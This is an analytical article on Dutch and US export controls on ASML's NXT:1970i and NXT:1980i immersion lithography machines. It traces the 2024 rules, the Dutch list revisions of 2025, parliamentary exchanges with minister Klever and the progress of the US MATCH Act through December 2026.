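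The package contains two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. One applies to certain types of equipment bound for Macau or countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The other applies to buyers that BIS has marked with a "Footnote 5" on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need special permission to receive goods under US jurisdiction. Exporters had asked BIS to name the advanced plants, which the 2023 rule had not done, and the additions to the Entity List partly met that request.

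By then the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i class had a new US code, 3B993.f.1. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's provisions on US content, as they stood in January 2025, the destination-based rule lists the code for more accurate immersion machines but not 3B993.f.1. The rule for Footnote 5 buyers covers the remaining chipmaking equipment, including 3B993.f.1. For those buyers, a single American chip inside the machine is enough to remove the 25% threshold.

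The final rule did not cover Dutch exports because it exempted allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, as Hawkins had reported a week earlier. The exemption applies to equipment shipped from a country on a list in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The zero-percent rule and its exception also remained in place.

| US provision after December 2024 | Does it cover the NXT:1980i class? | What spares exports from the Netherlands |
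|---|---|---|
| Zero-percent rule | Yes, for advanced logic plants | The Dutch listing of September 2024 |
| Foreign direct product rule by destination | No | Nothing needed |
| Foreign direct product rule for Footnote 5 buyers | Yes | The US list of exempt countries |

Dutch control over the two models thus depended on two separate exceptions. The Netherlands can keep the first by leaving the machines on its own list, but BIS can withdraw the second by amending the EAR. The exemption also does not necessarily cover the resale of a machine from another country. A chipmaker in Taiwan that sold a used NXT:1980i to a Footnote 5 buyer could need a US licence, even though ASML would need only a Dutch licence to ship a new machine from Veldhoven to the same buyer.

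### Protest from Beijing, questions in The Hague

China's commerce ministry said on 8 September that it was "dissatisfied" with the Dutch decision. Reuters' *China 'dissatisfied' with new Dutch export controls on ASML chipmaking tools* (2024) quotes the ministry's charge that the United States coerces other countries into tightening controls "in order to maintain its global hegemony". Xinhua's *China expresses dissatisfaction with Netherlands export control expansion* (2024) adds that the Chinese and Dutch governments had recently held repeated talks on the subject at several levels. The ministry urged the Netherlands to respect the spirit of contract and not to abuse export controls. Klever had said when announcing the order that she acted "for our safety", and she later stressed to parliament that the measure was country-neutral, but neither statement addresses the charge of coercion.

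There were also reports of threats against ASML itself. On 1 September the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, warned in an editorial that ASML would suffer significant losses if it lost the Chinese market. Three days later Het Financieele Dagblad reported that Beijing was threatening to shut the company out. The MPs Daniëlle Hirsch and Joris Thijssen asked whether China had conveyed such a threat officially and what it would cost. In the written exchange, *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen (beiden GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Ministers* (Hirsch, Thijssen and Klever, 2024), Klever declined to discuss confidential diplomatic conversations or to speculate about measures other countries might take. The claim that China made an official threat therefore rests on the newspaper's report.

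Klever was just as guarded about the American role. When two members of the liberal VVD asked about it in Kamminga, Martens-America and Klever's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD) aan de Ministers* (2024), she replied that the Netherlands had intensive contacts on export controls with countries inside and outside the EU, including the United States. Dassen asked whether she had negotiated over the order and whether the Americans had promised anything in return. She answered that the Netherlands ultimately decides for itself, and that she would say nothing about the content of talks with foreign partners.

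Dassen also objected that withholding the machines would force China to develop its own, and that Europe would then lose a bargaining chip it might need to obtain Chinese technology. Klever wrote that she had taken note of his view and that export control was not an export ban. This did not answer his argument, but the distinction has some merit, because a government that can grant or refuse licences keeps its bargaining chip for as long as buyers still need the machines.

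Dassen returned to the subject in November, after a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked ASML and four other equipment makers for details of their sales to China. In Dassen and Klever's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister president* (2024), he asked whether the government would consider the EU's anti-coercion instrument, which allows the EU to retaliate against countries that use economic pressure to force a change of policy. Klever saw no reason to, saying that the Netherlands takes its own measures based on its own security concerns. She could hardly have answered otherwise without conceding that the pressure had worked, so her answer is weak evidence of whether it had.

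Dassen also asked what Klever was preparing in case the United States imposed new restrictions on ASML. In her reply of 18 December, Klever named no countermeasure. She wrote that ASML has sites in the United States and must therefore also comply with American rules.

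## Whether Dutch control held, 2025 to December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the Netherlands still required licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The government rewrote its list of controlled chipmaking equipment twice in 2025 and kept the entry for these machines both times. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the US government had made no substantive change to its own controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024. The challenge to Dutch control came from Congress, where the MATCH Act was close to passing in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The act would press allies to stop selling immersion DUV machines to China.

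### The entry in the Dutch lists of 2025

Klever signed the first revision on 13 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. In the annex published in the Staatscourant, the entry for the two models kept its code, 3B801.f.6, and its overlay limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nm. Most of the additions concerned equipment and software that help a chipmaker get more out of the machines it already has.

One addition, 3B801.f.7, covers equipment designed or modified to raise the hourly output of a listed immersion machine by at least 1%. The NXT:1980Fi prints 330 wafers an hour, so equipment that added four wafers an hour would need a Dutch licence. Specially designed parts already needed one, but the new entry also covers general-purpose equipment adapted for that purpose.

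Other entries cover systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, and certain systems that measure overlay on production wafers to within 0.5 nm. Chipmakers can use such precise measurements to correct some alignment errors in later exposures, which is valuable in multipatterning. The list also includes software that predicts how a pattern will print and adjusts DUV masks accordingly. These tools can partly make up for a less accurate lithography machine, which may be why the ministry listed them, although in its explanatory note it gives only the general reason that advanced chips have military uses.

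The ministry gave companies almost eleven weeks' notice of this revision so that they would have as much time as possible to prepare. The one day's notice in September 2024 looks even more unusual by comparison.

The second revision followed a new version of Annex I, the EU's common control list, which took effect on 15 November 2025 and included many items that the Netherlands had listed on its own. Aukje de Vries, the State Secretary for Foreign Affairs, removed those items from the Dutch list in an order published on 24 November and retroactive to the 15th (Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025). The more accurate immersion machines, with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less, moved to the EU list as 3B501.f.1.b. The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i class stayed on the Dutch list as 3B801.f.6, together with its software and technology entries.

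Only a Dutch national control therefore now covers the older machines, while an EU control covers the better ones. A German chipmaker that wants to ship a used NXT:2000i to China must apply for a licence in Germany, but the gap for used NXT:1980i machines remains. The Dutch government had hoped to avoid such gaps, and Klever wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) that it wanted its national entries on European and multilateral lists as far as possible. De Vries did not explain why the EU had adopted the control for one class of machine but not the other.

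For the exception in the US zero-percent rule, a national entry is still enough.

### Licences, sales and the machines already in China

It is harder to establish how the government has decided applications for these licences. It publishes monthly reports on dual-use licences and a yearly review. Klever wrote in the letter accompanying the 2023 review that the government had refused fewer dual-use applications, but that the total value of the refused applications had risen. Those trends predate the September 2024 order and cover all dual-use goods, so they don't show how the government has treated ASML's two older models. The ministry's 2024 forecast of application numbers doesn't show this either.

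ASML's sales provide some indirect evidence. China accounted for 49% of its revenue from lithography machines in the second quarter of 2024, shortly before the order, and 41% of system sales for the whole year. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in October 2026 ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its total sales for the year. Total sales include servicing, so the figures are not quite comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a fall of about half.

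The Dutch order is probably not the main explanation either. China's share falls whenever sales elsewhere grow faster, and the AI chip boom has sustained orders for ASML's most advanced machines, which China cannot buy. Fouquet told investors the same month that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond. He would have had less reason for confidence if the Dutch government were refusing most licence applications for immersion machines, but he was speaking of demand in general, which includes dry machines that need no Dutch licence.

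Machines of this class that left the Netherlands before 7 September 2024 needed no Dutch licence, so the minister could attach no conditions to their use or resale. Machines ASML has shipped since the order are subject to whatever conditions the minister set. ASML's accounts do not show how many machines China has in either group. The first group is probably larger, because ASML had been selling the NXT:1980i for nine years before the order, and Chinese buying was heavy in the months just before it.

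Dutch law affects the older group only through the parts, software and repair instructions that the machines need from abroad. Governments can therefore influence what China's existing machines can produce mainly through servicing, which became one of the most disputed parts of the MATCH Act.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. The House bill had 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. For the committee's meeting that day, Baumgartner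 offered a rewritten text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

Both texts would have US officials press allied suppliers to adopt "countrywide controls" on key chipmaking equipment. A government with such controls would generally refuse exports to any plant in China, whatever the plant makes. Existing plants owned by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern would be exempt. A Chinese-owned factory making 28 nm chips, which the 2023 US rule had not restricted, would lose access to new immersion machines.

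Allies would also have to cut off certain Chinese factories from almost any product that contains American components or technology. These factories include those that make advanced-node chips and those of every Chinese company that builds chipmaking equipment. The Senate bill adds all of Huawei's factories and all those of the chipmaker Hua Hong.

The Senate bill lists "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines". The House text would cover nearly the same machines by removing the overlay limits from 3B993.f.1, the US control list's entry for the NXT:1980i class. Without those limits, the entry would also cover the NXT:1965Ci, which the rules of 2023 and 2024 did not.

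US officials could add equipment if they found that China did not make anything comparable in large enough numbers. Dry lithography machines might meet that test, although neither text names them.

Both texts define servicing broadly, as installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely. This definition would cover an ASML engineer based in China who recalibrates a machine without ordering anything from abroad, but the Dutch requirement would not, because it applies only to what crosses the border.

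| | House text, April 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines covered | All that can print 45 nm or finer | All |
| New machines for Chinese-owned plants | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of denial |
| Time for allies to align | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

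A strict administration could read the House text as setting a presumption of denial for servicing as well as for exports. The main provisions require a licence for servicing and set no presumption against granting one. But a later clause requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the clause before it describes a presumption of denial for exports.

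If an ally did not align in time, the Commerce Department would have to impose US controls on that ally's exports. The Senate bill first requires officials to certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm US national security. The House text requires only a list of the countries that have not aligned.

The department could claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves or restrict the use of American components inside them. The House text lists deep ultraviolet light sources and lasers among the components officials are to examine. Washington could therefore block the supply of American-made parts, such as Cymer's laser components, without relying on ASML to accept that American law applied in Veldhoven.

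### Why a Dutch listing would no longer be enough

In 2024 the United States left licensing to the Dutch once the item was on their control list, regardless of how The Hague then decided applications. Under the MATCH Act those decisions would matter, because US agencies could lift the Act's new controls only if Dutch controls and licensing policy had the same practical effect as the American ones. Even then, the agencies could choose to keep the new controls.

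They would also have to keep monitoring the Dutch controls, and if they found that the Netherlands had materially weakened them, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. Under the House text, weakening includes changes in "licensing administration policies or practices", so the minister could lose the arrangement by granting too many licences, even if the order itself stayed the same. ASML might still apply to Dutch customs for licences, but Washington would in effect have decided the outcome for most Chinese plants.

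The current Dutch rules would fail this test. The government could fairly easily cover the NXT:1965Ci by removing the 2.40 nm ceiling from its annex. A standing policy of refusing licences for China would be a much bigger step, because the Dutch requirement is country-neutral and officials assess each case separately. The ban on supplying particular factories would also be difficult. The Netherlands can already require licences for unlisted goods case by case, and did so in 2023 for goods that posed a security risk, but the bill calls for a permanent restriction on nearly everything those factories buy.

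The House text mentions removing allied countries' exemptions as one way to extend US control, which would put at risk the Dutch exemption from the December 2024 foreign direct product rule. Both texts would also extend US control to foreign goods with any controlled US content, so ASML could no longer rely on keeping that content below 25%.

### The case for the bill and the replies to it

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue in the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that China should not be able to buy from allies the machines it cannot build itself. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and describes it as closing a gap between US and allied controls. The findings in the Senate text name SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies as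 trying to make advanced-node chips that matter to the Chinese military.

SMIC's 7 nm processor supports the claim that Chinese factories can make advanced chips with immersion machines. Countrywide controls also address a weakness in licensing by end use, which is that licensing officers depend heavily on what the buyer declares. But these controls would deny machines to many factories that make only older chips in order to stop a smaller number from making advanced ones.

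The sponsors also have a commercial concern. Both texts refer to a level playing field, and the House version forbids officials from using the deadline extension in a way that harms US companies' technological lead over allied ones. These provisions give some support to Fouquet's 2024 complaint that American restrictions had become more economically motivated. They are also consistent with the security argument, since a US ban achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese supplier takes the order.

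The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November 2026. It did so on grounds of sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November the cabinet said that the Netherlands would not be dictated to, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had made a similar point in Beijing the day before, saying that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export control, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026).

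This was a much harder line than Schreinemacher took on the US rule of 2023, but the government also has more to object to in a bill that would prescribe the result of Dutch licensing. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), Prime Minister Rob Jetten also argued in Paris on 2 December that existing agreements were enough to deal with concerns about advanced technology. His claim is difficult to assess from outside because it depends on which licences the Dutch government has refused.

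IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. This is best read as an upper limit, because neither text bans dry machines for ordinary Chinese plants outright and ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned factories in China. The loss would approach that limit if US officials added dry machines to the list or refused most servicing.

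ASML objects that the bill would defeat its purpose. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, told reporters in October that it would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to the Reuters report that Zhang cites. The company has an interest in saying so, but this is plausible because a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML has to buy from a domestic supplier, even if its first machines are poor. Chinese toolmakers would gain customers and experience from seeing their machines used in production.

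The bill's drafters anticipated part of this and treated the factories of Chinese toolmakers as restricted sites, which would deny those companies foreign components as well. Substitutes would arrive sooner if the guaranteed demand helped Chinese toolmakers more than the loss of parts hurt them. The existing controls already give China strong reasons to develop its own machines, so the bill might speed up an effort that is well under way, though nobody can yet measure by how much.

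### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Congressional leaders chose to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he approved the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills on 3 December. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

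The version then under negotiation drew on both April texts. Allies would have 150 days to align, as in the Senate bill. On servicing, the negotiators had moved towards the House text, so ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so. How often the Commerce Department would grant that permission matters as much to Chinese factories as the bill's wording.

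Dagblad010 reported that Congress was due to vote in mid-December and that the bill had almost no chance of failing while it remained attached to the defence budget. Congress could still detach it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove a similar measure on AI chips from that year's defence bill.

The Dutch government sought a similar removal. Jetten said on 27 November that he would raise the matter with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). On 4 December he announced that the cabinet would write to Congress, following a letter from the Tweede Kamer (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, then arranged an urgent trip to Washington, which *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (The Hague Insider, 2026)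 described as a last-minute effort.

Dutch licensing would not end immediately even if Congress passed the bill. If Trump signed it on 31 December with the 150-day period intact, the Netherlands would have until 30 May 2027 to align its controls. An extension like the one in the Senate bill could move that deadline to late August.
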